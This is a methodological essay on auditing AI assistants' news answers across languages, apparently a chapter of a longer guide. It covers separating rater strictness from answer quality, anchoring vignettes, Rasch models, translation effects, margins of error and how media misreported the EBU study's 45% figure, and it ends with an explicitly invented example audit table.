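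A harder problem is deciding which failures are serious. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to a survey method that King and colleagues developed, points out that researchers can use public records to check what people say about voting, and medical tests to check what they say about their health. An auditor can similarly check whether a date in an answer is wrong. But someone has to judge whether the wrong date is a serious failure, because no public record shows that.

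If a central panel decides, working from translations, the corrected rates show how often the answers fail by that panel's standard, including any misunderstandings about local affairs. Senior journalists in each language know those affairs better, but they may share their newsroom's idea of what matters. Suppose the senior journalists in pool 2's newsroom find a significant issue in only 30% of the answers. By their standard, the reported rate needs almost no correction, and the gap between the pools remains. King and colleagues describe the same difficulty with survey questions that experts consider comparable across groups. Using these questions as a reference leaves open how the experts know they are comparable.

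### Giving rater pools something in common

To separate strictness from quality, the auditor needs either people who rate in both languages or answers that both pools rate.

A bilingual journalist is presumably about equally strict in both languages. If ten journalists who grade Finnish and Swedish answers fail noticeably more of the Finnish ones, strictness is an unlikely explanation. But people may overlook a misleading emphasis in their second language, and they may know less about the country where people speak it. Qualified raters fluent in both Lithuanian and Portuguese are also hard to find. An auditor with 14 languages, including English, could link the other 13 to English, which takes 13 groups of bilingual raters instead of 91 for all possible pairs. The comparison between Lithuanian and Portuguese would then contain the errors of both languages' links to English.

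Rater pools that share a language can grade each other's answers without translation. Four of the EBU study's 23 sets were in English, three each in French and German, and two each in Dutch and Swedish. If DW and the BBC had graded a sample of each other's answers, they could have measured how much of the 16-point gap between them came from strictness. Such exchanges would show how much newsrooms typically differ in strictness, though not whether German raters are stricter than Finnish ones. The underlying rates in the study seem to have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If exchanges showed that strictness alone produces a standard deviation of 7 points, it would account for about half of the variance (7² / 10² = 0.49).

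Another option is to have every pool rate the same few anchor items. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all raters in a scoring session for the Test of Spoken English rated six benchmark recordings in addition to their normal work. Smaller sets of these recordings also connected the raters well enough to place everyone on a single scale. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) also recommends giving all raters the same linking set if most examinees receive only one rating, as is the case in most audits.

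A connection can still be weak, because six anchor items are too few to measure one person's strictness precisely. A journalist's failure rate on six answers has a standard error of up to 20 percentage points, though for a pool of twelve journalists it falls to about 6 points. Six anchor items for each of the EBU study's 271 journalists would also have meant 1,626 more ratings, an increase of 60%. Supplying the correct facts with each anchor item would save most of the rating time, but the auditor would then learn only how journalists grade flaws, not how many they notice.

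The language test also had an advantage over a multilingual audit, because all its recordings were in English. An auditor can use English anchor items if all the journalists read English well, although they may read it less critically than their own language. Otherwise, the auditor needs to have the anchor items translated.

Translated answers can also contain planted errors. The auditor takes an answer that experts have checked, changes a date or removes an important fact, and has professionals translate it into every language. The share of planted errors that each rater pool catches gives its sensitivity, and the share of unaltered answers that it passes gives its specificity. The main weakness is that translators can introduce their own errors. In the machine-translated test questions that Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors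 on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time in Danish, and feet became metres in Slovenian. Such a slip would give the Danish or Slovenian raters a second error to find. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones assistants make, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed a cheaper solution for surveys. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese, although Mexican voters had recently removed the governing party in a free and fair election.

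The respondents also rated five invented people, each of whom lacks clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is likely to win and has promised to deal with the problem. Moses cannot vote, thinks that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. Since every respondent read about the same people, differences in these ratings reflect how respondents use the scale. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses. When King and colleagues compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the five characters, Mexico ranked above China.

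In an audit, the vignettes would be short descriptions of flaws. Suppose two journalists use a severity scale from 1 to 5, and each gives a different answer a 3. They also grade three vignettes:

| | Rater in Helsinki | Rater in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| A. An answer misspells a minister's name | 1 | 1 |
| B. An answer gives the wrong year for an old election | 3 | 2 |
| C. An answer overstates the maximum dose of a medicine | 5 | 4 |
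| The real answer | 3 | 3 |

The rater in Helsinki considers their real answer as bad as B, while the rater in Lisbon places theirs between B and C. Both answers received a 3, but the Lisbon answer is worse when measured against the same examples. With three vignettes, King and colleagues' method converts these comparisons into a score from 1 (below A) to 7 (above C), where 4 means equal to B and 5 means between B and C. The Helsinki answer scores 4 and the Lisbon answer scores 5.

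The method loses information when a rater gives several vignettes the same grade. This would happen often with the EBU's three grades, so a finer scale would work better. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers later methods for choosing and evaluating vignettes.

Vignettes depend on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that raters grade the vignettes and the real answers by the same standard. A journalist might be harsher about a flaw in a one-line description, where nothing distracts from it, than about the same flaw in a long, otherwise helpful answer. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette to describe the same severity. A vignette about an outdated list of NATO members might violate this, because the error could matter more to readers in Finland, which joined in 2023, than to readers in Portugal, a founding member.

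Raters can grade five vignettes in a few minutes because they don't have to research anything. King and colleagues' statistical version saves more time because only a random subsample of raters has to grade the vignettes. But vignettes can't show which pool overlooks more flaws, because raters are told what the flaw is. Using planted errors as well would cover both strictness and overlooked flaws.

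### The many-facet Rasch model

Once several pools have rated the same anchor items, the auditor needs a way to turn the results into corrections for all the other ratings. One common choice comes from language exams. As Eckes (2009) explains in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, the basic Rasch model includes only examinees and test items, and the many-facet version adds further influences, or facets, such as raters, criteria and tasks. Buchanan (2017), in *Many Facet Rasch Model*, gives Linacre's formula:

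ln(P<sub>nijk</sub> / P<sub>nij(k−1)</sub>) = B<sub>n</sub> − D<sub>i</sub> − C<sub>j</sub> − F<sub>k</sub>

To use it for an audit, count "significant issues" as grade 0, "some issues" as 1 and "no issues" as 2, so that higher grades are better. The terms then mean the following:

- P<sub>nijk</sub> is the probability that rater j gives answer n grade k on criterion i. P<sub>nij(k−1)</sub> is the probability of the grade below.
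- B<sub>n</sub> is the quality of the answer.
- D<sub>i</sub> is how demanding the criterion is.
- C<sub>j</sub> is the rater's strictness.
- F<sub>k</sub> is how hard it is for an answer to get from grade k − 1 to grade k.

If an answer has a quality of 1 and D and F are 0, the right-hand side is 1 for a rater with a strictness of 0. When this rater gives one of the two lowest grades, it will be "some issues" 73% of the time and "significant issues" 27%. For a rater with a strictness of 1.5, the right-hand side is −0.5, and the share of "some issues" among those two grades falls to 38%.

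The grades depend only on the difference between quality and strictness. Suppose the Portuguese answers have an average quality of 2 and their raters an average strictness of 1. An average quality of 1 and strictness of 0 would produce the same grades. If the Portuguese raters grade no answers in common with the other pools, the data cannot show which pair of values is correct. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the program Facets, warns that the program will then report only one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. Only results within a connected group of ratings are directly comparable.

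Sharing the same criteria does not connect the pools of raters, though it lets the auditor compare the criteria with each other, for example to see whether sourcing is more demanding than context. In the EBU study, even journalists in the same newsroom had no graded answers in common, because the published method had one journalist grade each answer. In this model, each of the 271 journalists would form a separate group.

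An analyst could connect the rater pools by estimating one quality value for ChatGPT instead of one for each of its answers, since every pool rated ChatGPT. But this assumes that ChatGPT is equally good in Finnish and Portuguese, which is what the auditor wants to find out. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* notes that analysts who discover the disconnection only after the ratings are complete have to impose constraints to make the groups roughly comparable. The whole difference in ratings between languages is then attributed to quality if they assume that all pools are equally strict on average, or to strictness if they assume that the answers are equally good. It is better to start the analysis when the first ratings come in, while the auditor can still change who rates what.

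Anchor items remove this freedom because each has one quality value, whoever rates it. If the Finnish journalists are 0.8 units harsher than the Portuguese ones on the anchor items, the model treats them as 0.8 units stricter and raises its quality estimates for the other Finnish answers accordingly.

According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the model treats each rater as an independent expert with a specific degree of leniency or strictness. Raters don't have to agree, but each has to be consistent. A newsroom that is strict about sourcing and lenient about context doesn't fit this description, so the auditor should compare the pools' strictness separately for each criterion. The model also can't separate lenient raters from those who overlook flaws, because both give high grades.

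### Why rater pools differ

**Response styles.** Survey researchers have long known that people use scales differently. King and colleagues mention habits such as agreeing with any question and choosing the ends of a scale. The second habit could affect an audit considerably. Suppose one pool of raters gives 20% of answers "no issues", 35% "some issues" and 45% "significant issues". A second pool sees answers of the same quality but avoids the middle grade. Of the answers the first pool would grade "some issues", it grades a third "significant issues" and a third "no issues". Its share of significant issues is then 57% instead of 45%, while its share of answers with any issue is 68% instead of 80%. Greater strictness would normally raise both figures, so comparing them can reveal this habit.

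A tendency to agree matters most with yes/no questions. Journalists in the EBU study judged whether the sources supported the claims, where "yes" is good, and whether the answer introduced editorialisation, where "yes" is bad. Answer options such as "no issues" probably prevented most of the bias. Trained journalists with written definitions may be less prone to either habit than survey respondents, so an auditor should check for both before correcting for them.

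"Significant" and "material" are hard to translate. In German, "signifikant" often suggests statistical significance, so "erheblich" may be closer to what the EBU meant. "Material" is riskier because in French legal language an "erreur matérielle" is a clerical error, such as a typing mistake in a judgment. The Spanish "error material" and the Italian "errore materiale" mean the same. A literal translation could therefore lead raters to fail an answer for the kind of slip that the EBU wanted them to treat as minor.

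Back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into English, might not catch this, because "erreur matérielle" can easily become "material error" again. Asking a few raters to explain the definition in their own words, or to grade borderline examples before the audit starts, would be more likely to catch it.

Assistants may also respond differently to a translated question than to one that a native speaker wrote. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Déjà Vu* with 250 questions and instructions that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish. They machine-translated each one into another language and back, then gave both versions to two language models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o judged which model's response was better. On average, Aya's share of wins was 0.18 higher than Gemma's with the original wording and 0.32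 higher after translation.

The size of the effect depended on the translator, with an average change of 0.14 for Aya Expanse 32B but only 0.02 for Google Translate. The rise from 0.18 to 0.32 therefore seems to reflect translations by Aya Expanse 32B, a larger relative of the winning model, and other translators had less influence. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Aya copes better with translated text because its training included such text. The experiment shows that translation can change a comparison between models, but it does not show how translation affects severity ratings, because no human graded the responses.

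Thellmann and colleagues measured how translation errors affected whether models answered correctly. Eight models answered school, university and maths questions in English and in translations made by the program DeepL. When the translation contained an error, models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, after allowing for whether they had answered the English version correctly and for problems in the original. For questions that a model had answered correctly in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

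These are associations, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons. Even if translation errors caused the whole 6 to 8 points, and every question in one language had an error while none in another did, such errors would explain only a small part of the EBU study's spread. The EBU's questions were also much simpler, and the broadcasters handled the translation themselves.

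Kreutzer and colleagues recommend using questions that people wrote in the target language. This creates a problem for an audit, because newsrooms that write their own questions may choose harder ones. The EBU study's mix of common questions and optional local ones is a sensible compromise if the auditor reports the two groups separately.

An auditor can choose among many experienced raters for English or German, but may have to accept whoever is available for a smaller language. If these raters miss more errors, the answers in their language will look better. With very few raters, one person's habits can also look like a property of the language. Thellmann and colleagues had one professional per language mark translation errors in nine languages and compared the results with GPT-5.2's. F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78. GPT-5.2 may be much worse in some of these languages, or some of the annotators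 may have marked errors in an unusual way. One annotator and 25 texts per language are too few to tell which.

**Related varieties.** *SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) collected error annotations for translations from English into two closely related languages, Mandarin and Cantonese. The same small model produced both sets of translations, and native speakers of each language annotated them. The Mandarin annotators marked 1.93 errors per sentence and the Cantonese annotators 6.38. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model performs worse in Cantonese, which has much less training data.

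They are probably right to some extent, but the counts suggest that the two groups also worked differently:

| Errors per 1,000 sentences | Mandarin | Cantonese |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 816 | 1,076 |
| Minor | 1,059 | 5,240 |
| Typography | 66 | 1,661 |
| Unintelligible passages | 99 | 1 |

Annotators marked about five times as many minor errors in Cantonese as in Mandarin, but only a third more major ones. They marked almost no Cantonese passages as unintelligible, which is odd if the Cantonese translations were so much worse. Perhaps the Mandarin annotators marked a garbled passage as one unintelligible stretch, while the Cantonese annotators listed each mistake in it. The two groups also had different practice rounds. Annotators were told to accept alternative spellings, but Cantonese has no generally accepted written standard, so they had to decide what counted as one.

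A group of people who read both languages well could settle much of this by annotating a sample of each. Auditors should also agree in advance how to grade an answer in the wrong variety of a language, because that rule can decide most of the grades, as it did for Egyptian Arabic.

### When disagreement is information

All these corrections treat differences between rater pools as bias to be removed. But people in different countries may also disagree about severity because the same flaw has different consequences where they live or because they have different values.

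*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The survey covered 66 kinds of harmful content, from clickbait to child exploitation, and each participant saw a random half of them. Participants said how large a fine the person who posted the content should pay, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two amounts to measure severity.

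Correlations between pairs of countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). Countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest content. They disagreed most about content in the middle, such as marijuana sales, whose position had a standard deviation of almost 16 places. For 18 of the 66 kinds of content, the highest and lowest positions were at least 33 places apart. Vietnam and Indonesia ranked false news as more severe than the other countries did, which is especially relevant to audits of news answers.

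These differences cannot come from overall strictness, because Jiang and colleagues rescaled each participant's amounts to the same range to account for different currencies and incomes. Someone who sets heavy fines therefore counts the same as someone who sets light ones, as long as their fines are in the same proportions across offences. The remaining differences are disagreements about which content is worse, and an auditor would not remove them by correcting only for each pool's general strictness.

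Some of the difference between the countries' rankings is probably chance. Each kind of content received only about 100 ratings per country, and when several items have similar scores, a small difference can move one of them many places. Items at the top or bottom of a ranking can move in only one direction, which makes the countries appear to agree more about them. Translation may also have contributed, because each country answered in a different language. Facebook funded the research and commented on its design, but had no part in collecting or analysing the data.

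Other studies found that countries differ. *Harmless Cursing or Hateful Comments* (2020) tested ten social media posts and found no universal understanding of hate speech, with clear differences between the United States and Europe. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* reports that people saw more harm in harassment if they had little trust in others or in the safety of their neighbourhood. They may be right, because an online threat is more worrying where people have reason to fear that someone will carry it out.

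A journalist who passes a wrong news answer without opening the source has made a mistake. But if Finnish journalists fail an outdated list of NATO members and Portuguese journalists pass it, both groups may have judged the consequences for their own readers correctly. If the list is an anchor item, the Rasch model counts this difference as Finnish strictness and subtracts it from all other Finnish ratings.

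Anchor items on several subjects help to separate rater strictness from real differences between languages. If the Finnish journalists are harsher about all of sport, medicine and NATO, they are probably just stricter. If they are harsher only about NATO, the auditor should ask them why. Having the same people regrade some answers later also helps, because a reasoned local judgement should be stable, while a hasty or arbitrary grade often changes.

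### One standard or several

Comparing languages requires a common standard. Without one, an assistant could get a better result in one country simply because journalists there expect less of it. Users in a small country have as much reason to want correct medical information as those in a large one. Developers also need figures that mean the same thing everywhere to know where to improve a product.

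But somebody has to write the common standard, and that person's assumptions apply everywhere it is used. Jiang and colleagues criticise social media companies for writing rules from an American point of view and then translating them. Such rules may leave out harms that people elsewhere experience, and researchers can't find those harms with a survey based on the same categories, as theirs was. Audits can have the same problem. For example, Brazilian and Portuguese raters would probably be quicker than British ones to suggest that the EBU and BBC's list of failure modes include answering in the wrong variety of a language. Local raters should therefore be able to report serious flaws that the form doesn't mention.

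Jiang and colleagues favour adapting rules to countries or groups of countries, but they warn that too many local rules become fragmented and inefficient, and that a widely held local view can still be unethical. They add that the opinions of ordinary users should not be the gold standard for policy. Journalists' opinions should not be the gold standard for severity either, because presenting a government's claims as fact misleads readers even if a whole newsroom considers it harmless.

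For most multilingual audits, it makes sense to publish both a local and a common result. Raters grade the answers by what they would mean for a reader in their own country, and the auditor uses vignettes and planted errors to adjust those grades to a common reference. In the example with two pools, the audit would report 30% for pool 2 by its own standard and 40% by the common one. The broadcaster can use the first figure to see how often its own journalists would object to an answer, and the second to compare with pool 1's 40%. If an auditor cannot afford the common reference, the local figures are still useful within each country, but the auditor should not rank the languages by them.

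## Reporting error severity

### What each kind of result leaves out

After the raters finish, an auditor must decide how to report their thousands of grades. The usual options are the share of answers with a significant issue, the full breakdown by severity level, a weighted score, and the average number of errors per answer.

The share of answers with a significant issue is easy to understand, but it treats all failed answers alike. According to the appendix to the EBU report, journalists gave 2,133 significant ratings to 2,709 answers, counting the separate question about quotations. About 1,220 answers failed, so a failed answer had 1.75 significant ratings on average. Gemini failed about twice as often as ChatGPT (76% against 36%), but its failed answers averaged fewer significant ratings (about 1.6 against 1.9) because many of them failed only on sourcing.

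These are ratings of whole answers, so a journalist who found four wrong dates in an answer still gave it a single grade for accuracy. To report errors per answer, an auditor needs raters who record each error separately, as MQM and ESA raters do. The average number of errors per answer still doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An average of one serious error across 100 answers could mean that every answer has one and fails, or that ten answers have ten each and the other 90 pass. The average would also favour Copilot because it gave the shortest answers in the EBU study, even though it left out important context more often than the other assistants.

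A full breakdown by severity level can reveal patterns that a single percentage cannot. In the EBU study, journalists graded the issues as significant, rather than "some issues", in 36% of the answers with accuracy issues, 31% of those with context issues and 56% of those with sourcing issues. The sourcing share was higher because of Gemini, which had 483 significant sourcing issues and 86 lesser ones. For the other three assistants together, the share was 38%. A careful reader of the breakdown would suspect that a special rule applied to many of Gemini's answers, and the EBU did automatically fail answers without a direct link. But a breakdown by criterion doesn't show which grades belong to the same answer, so readers can't use it to calculate the share of answers with at least one significant issue, which was 45%.

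With a weighted score, the choice of severity weights can change which assistant scores best. The next table uses the EBU's counts for factual accuracy, excluding the question on quotations. A rating of "Some issues" counts as one point.

| | Significant issues | Any issue | Points per answer if "significant" counts 5 | Points per answer if "significant" counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 51% | 1.31 | 0.71 |
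| Copilot | 18% | 45% | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| Gemini | 14% | 50% | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 16% | 46% | 1.11 | 0.62 |

Gemini had the fewest significant accuracy issues, but half of its answers had at least a minor one. It scores best if significant issues have a weight of 5, while Perplexity scores best if they have a weight of 2. A ranking would hide the effect of the weights, and also that the gaps between Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity are small enough to be due to chance. If auditors publish the breakdown by severity, readers can calculate the score with whatever weights they prefer.

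### How the number of criteria affects the headline

A single significant issue is enough to fail an answer, so each added criterion can raise the share of answers that fail. If 10% of answers fail on each criterion and the failures are independent, 27% of answers fail in an audit with three criteria, 41% with five, and 65% with ten.

The rates in the EBU study were 31% for sourcing, 20% for accuracy, 14% for context, and 6% each for editorialisation and opinion presented as fact. If these failures had been independent of each other, the share of answers with at least one would have been

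1 − 0.69 × 0.80 × 0.86 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 58%

The share would have been 31% if every answer with another issue had also had a sourcing issue, and 77% if no answer had more than one type of issue. It was 45%, so the issues tended to occur in the same answers. This is unsurprising, because a journalist can record one flaw under two criteria, and a strict journalist is probably strict on all of them.

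The calculation is slightly rough because the percentages have different bases. The 6% for editorialisation is a share of the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's own content, which is equivalent to 5% of all answers. Using 5% instead hardly changes the 58%. The accuracy figure includes misquotations, which only the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation could contain.

The EBU's figures also give an idea of the overall rate without the sourcing criterion. The report lists the rates excluding sourcing for 12 of the 30 questions, the six highest (38% to 48%) and the six lowest (9% to 18%). The other 18 must lie between 18% and 38%. Each question had about the same number of answers, so the overall rate without sourcing was between 23% and 35%. Dropping that criterion would thus have lowered the headline rate by 10 to 22 points for the same answers.

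Adding a criterion raises the headline figure. Suppose the journalists had also graded tone and failed 10% of answers on it, independently of the other criteria. The headline figure would have risen from 45% to about 50% (45% + 0.55 × 10%). An auditor who adds a criterion between two rounds should therefore calculate the new figure with and without it. The EBU did something similar when it compared the BBC's two rounds using only the criteria that both had measured in much the same way.

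### Margins of error when answers share a question

The EBU report gives the number of answers under each chart but no margins of error. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing test results, researchers in AI evaluation have largely treated such results as exact measurements and published them without error bars.

The simple formula for a margin of error ignores the fact that several assistants tend to fail the same hard questions, so four answers to one question carry less information than four answers to unrelated questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual correction, the design effect, which Kish proposed for surveys in 1965:

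design effect = 1 + (answers per question − 1) × correlation

The correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. This means 120 answers carry as much information as 120 / 1.6 = 75 independent ones, and the margin of error for a rate of 45% grows from 9 to 11 percentage points.

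Testing more assistants hardly reduces this margin. With a correlation of 0.2, answers to 30 questions provide no more information than 30 / 0.2 = 150 independent answers, however many assistants take part. An auditor who can collect more ratings should use them to cover more questions.

The loss can be much larger when there are many answers per question. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, about 45 questions come from each maintenance rule, and a model tends to get most of a rule's questions right or most of them wrong. Allowing for this widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

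Each question in the EBU study had about 90 answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the margin of error from the average result for each question, and the published rates without sourcing allow a rough estimate. If the 18 unpublished rates are spread evenly between 18% and 38%, the 30 rates have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. The standard error is then 10.6 / √30 ≈ 1.9 points, and the margin is about 4 points. Treating all 2,709 answers as independent would give a margin of less than 2 points. Miller also suggests publishing the number of questions next to the number of answers, so that readers can see how much the answers have in common.

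Even the wider margin may be somewhat too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that standard corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters, and with fewer they tend to understate the margin. The margin also covers only uncertainty from the choice of questions, not any error from raters being too strict. It is calculated as if the 30 questions were a random sample of news questions, which they were not.

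Using the same questions for every assistant helps when comparing them, because none gets an easier set. An auditor can subtract one assistant's result from another's on each question and average the differences. For two assistants that each answer 30 questions in one language and fail about 45% of them, this reduces the smallest statistically significant difference from about 25 percentage points to 23 if the correlation between their results is 0.2. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models, which suits an audit of four assistants better than six pairwise comparisons.

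### Small samples and many languages

Results for one assistant in one language are seldom useful with 30 questions, because they require a difference of 23 points, which is large. Even with all four assistants combined, a margin of 5 points would require about 610 answers, or 152 questions, per language.

Kreutzer and colleagues recommend testing whether differences are statistically significant and estimating power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Suppose assistants' answers fail 40% of the time in one language and 50% in another, and an auditor has 120 independent answers in each. The auditor would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Finding no significant differences between languages in such an audit is therefore weak evidence that the assistants do equally well in all of them.

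Testing many pairs of languages causes the opposite problem. Fourteen languages form 91 pairs, and if there were no real differences, about five pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. Kreutzer and colleagues mention the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 120 independent answers per language, this correction raises the difference needed for significance from 13 points to about 22.

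A statistically significant difference between languages may be too small to matter. With 10,000 answers per language, a difference of 2 points would be significant, but a slight difference in strictness between the rater pools could easily produce it.

How much data an auditor needs can depend on the language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the models Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 500 prompts in 23 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. Aya's share of wins was 0.49 higher than Qwen's on average, but the difference ranged from −0.21 in English, where Qwen won more often, to 0.93 in Hebrew. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a significant difference, while 300 Chinese prompts were not.

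Whether Qwen or Aya came out ahead also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The researchers later noticed that Qwen did better at lower temperatures, which make output less random. In Japanese and Portuguese, Qwen came out ahead at lower temperatures and Aya at the one they had used. This supports their advice to publish model versions, settings, exact prompts, outputs and the result for each prompt. If the EBU had published the grades for each answer, other researchers could calculate exactly the rate that excludes sourcing, instead of estimating a range.

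An average across languages also depends on each language's weight. Suppose 30% of assistants' answers fail in a language with 90 million speakers and 50% fail in one with 10 million. The average failure rate is 40% if the languages are weighted equally and 32% if they are weighted by number of speakers. Equal weights suit a developer who wants to support every language well. Weighting by speakers comes closer to what a typical user experiences, though the number of people who use assistants in each language would be a better weight. Weighting by speakers can also hide serious problems in smaller languages.

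The EBU's 45% comes from pooling all the answers, which differs from both methods. Each of the 23 sets had about 120 answers, so the sets count almost equally. English, which has four sets, therefore counts about four times as much as Georgian, which has one.

Kreutzer and colleagues recommend reporting results for each language alongside any average, and taking into account which languages a model supports. They also show that grouping languages can reveal differences in a model's rank. On a leaderboard for 21 European languages, Mixtral-8x7B ranked second overall and second in the languages with more than 50 million speakers, but fourth in those with fewer than 10 million. An audit could group its languages in the same way, as long as the auditor chooses the groups before seeing the results.

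### What became of "significant" in the news

In the headline of its press release, the EBU wrote that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", leaving out the report's phrase "significant issue". In its list of findings, it called significant sourcing issues "serious" and significant accuracy issues "major".

"Misrepresent" is too strong for many of these answers, because an answer that gets the facts right but has no link still counts toward the 45%. In the report, 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content had significant inaccuracies or misquotations involving that content. This is a narrower measure of misrepresentation, and it is probably too low as a general one because it excludes missing context and opinions wrongly attributed to a broadcaster.

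Other versions moved further from the report. Reuters' *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025) repeated "misrepresent", but RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) said that assistants "made errors about half the time". The trade article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* makes a similar claim in its headline. The claim is roughly true because journalists found at least minor inaccuracies in 48% of the answers, not because of the 45% figure.

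The next table shows how much the percentage depends on the exact claim. The fourth row is the estimate from above.

| Claim about the answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Had an issue of any kind | 81% |
| Contained at least a minor inaccuracy | 48% |
| Had a significant issue | 45% |
| Had a significant issue other than sourcing | 23–35% |
| Had a significant inaccuracy or misquotation | 20% |
| Misrepresented a participating broadcaster's content | 15% of the answers that referred to it |

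The 81% figure, which includes the 45% with significant issues, caused particular confusion. Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds* described it as the share with "a minor problem", and ASIS International, an association for security professionals, presented it as a figure for less severe issues. The summary above Reuters' *Top Chatbots Found to Misrepresent News* (2025), another version of the agency's story, described the 81% as "misstatements of news" and gave an accuracy range of 28% to 75%. That range seems to come from subtracting the sourcing figures, 72% for Gemini and below 25% for the others, from 100%.

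Some reporting mistakes were unrelated to the severity scale. Gizmodo gave the share of answers with accuracy issues as 30% instead of 20%. It also reported that almost half of the models had significant issues with the question about Trump's trade war, but the 48% referred to answers. ASIS International gave the BBC's own figure, 37%, as the result of the whole EBU study, which made the improvement since the BBC's first round look like a result for all the broadcasters. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 20% of answers featured hallucinated details and outdated information, but the EBU had named these only as examples of accuracy issues.

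Participants in the study also simplified its results. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) said in its opening lines that chatbots "struggle to distinguish facts from opinion", although only 6% of the answers had a significant issue of that kind (24% including minor issues). DW's director general, Barbara Massing, said in a statement on the EBU study that 45% of answers had "issues". Leaving out "significant" understates the result, because 81% of answers had an issue of some kind.

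A few accounts followed the report more closely. Al Jazeera called the responses "faulty" in its first sentence, but put "significant" in quotation marks and gave the correct number of answers, just over 2,700. Many others wrote 3,000, which includes the custom questions that the 45% figure excludes. The Pew Research Center correctly reported in its newsletter that 81% of responses had some kind of problem.

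Auditors can give reporters an accurate summary of the results that is easy to copy. For the EBU study, it might have been, "Journalists found a significant issue in 45% of answers, such as an error that could mislead readers or a missing link to a source."

### A model table

The table below reports an invented audit of three assistants in Finnish and Portuguese. Each answer's overall level is its worst grade on any criterion. The raters used the "borderline" box from the sample definition for accuracy, so the auditor can move the cutoff without regrading answers. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The intervals for the failure rates assume a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question, which gives a design effect of 1.4. The second ratings cover only one answer per question, so their intervals don't need adjusting for this correlation.

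| | Finnish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| **Definitions of a significant issue** | | |
| Accuracy | A reader would have a wrong answer to the question, or might act differently on health, safety, money or a legal matter | Same |
| Context | An omission would lead a reader to a wrong conclusion about the question | Same |
| Sourcing | No working link supports the main claim | Same |
| **Answers and raters** | | |
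| Answers | 300 (100 questions, 3 assistants) | 300 (same questions and assistants) |
| Journalists | 20 | 20 |
| Ratings per answer | 1, plus an independent second rating for 100 answers | Same |
| **Agreement on whether an answer has a significant issue** | | |
| Both raters said yes / only A / only B / neither | 31 / 9 / 9 / 51 | 21 / 9 / 9 / 61 |
| Percent agreement | 82% (74–90%) | 82% (74–90%) |
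| Kappa | 0.63 (0.47–0.78) | 0.57 (0.39–0.75) |
| **Answers by level** | | |
| No issue | 32% | 40% |
| Minor | 28% | 30% |
| Significant, borderline | 10% | 8% |
| Significant, clear | 30% | 22% |
| **Significant / minor issues by criterion** | | |
| Accuracy | 20% / 24% | 14% / 22% |
| Context | 15% / 20% | 10% / 18% |
| Sourcing | 18% / 16% | 13% / 15% |
| **Failure rate** | | |
| Main result (any significant issue) | 40% (33–47%) | 30% (24–36%) |
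| Looser line (clear cases only) | 30% (24–36%) | 22% (16–28%) |
| Stricter line (any issue) | 68% (62–74%) | 60% (53–67%) |
| Main line without sourcing | 29% | 21% |
| **Anchor items (60 translated answers, graded by both pools)** | | |
| Answers that the pool failed | 24 (40%) | 18 (30%) |
| Answers that only this pool failed | 9 | 3 |

The main failure rate is 10 points higher in Finnish, with a margin of about 9 points, and the Finnish rate is also higher under the looser and stricter lines. But the Finnish journalists also failed 10 points more of the anchor items, where both pools graded the same answers, with a margin of about 11 points. If the anchor items resemble the other answers, subtracting this gap from the first leaves a difference of 0 points, with a margin of about 14. The auditor can publish both failure rates, but has no good evidence that the assistants answered worse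 in Finnish.
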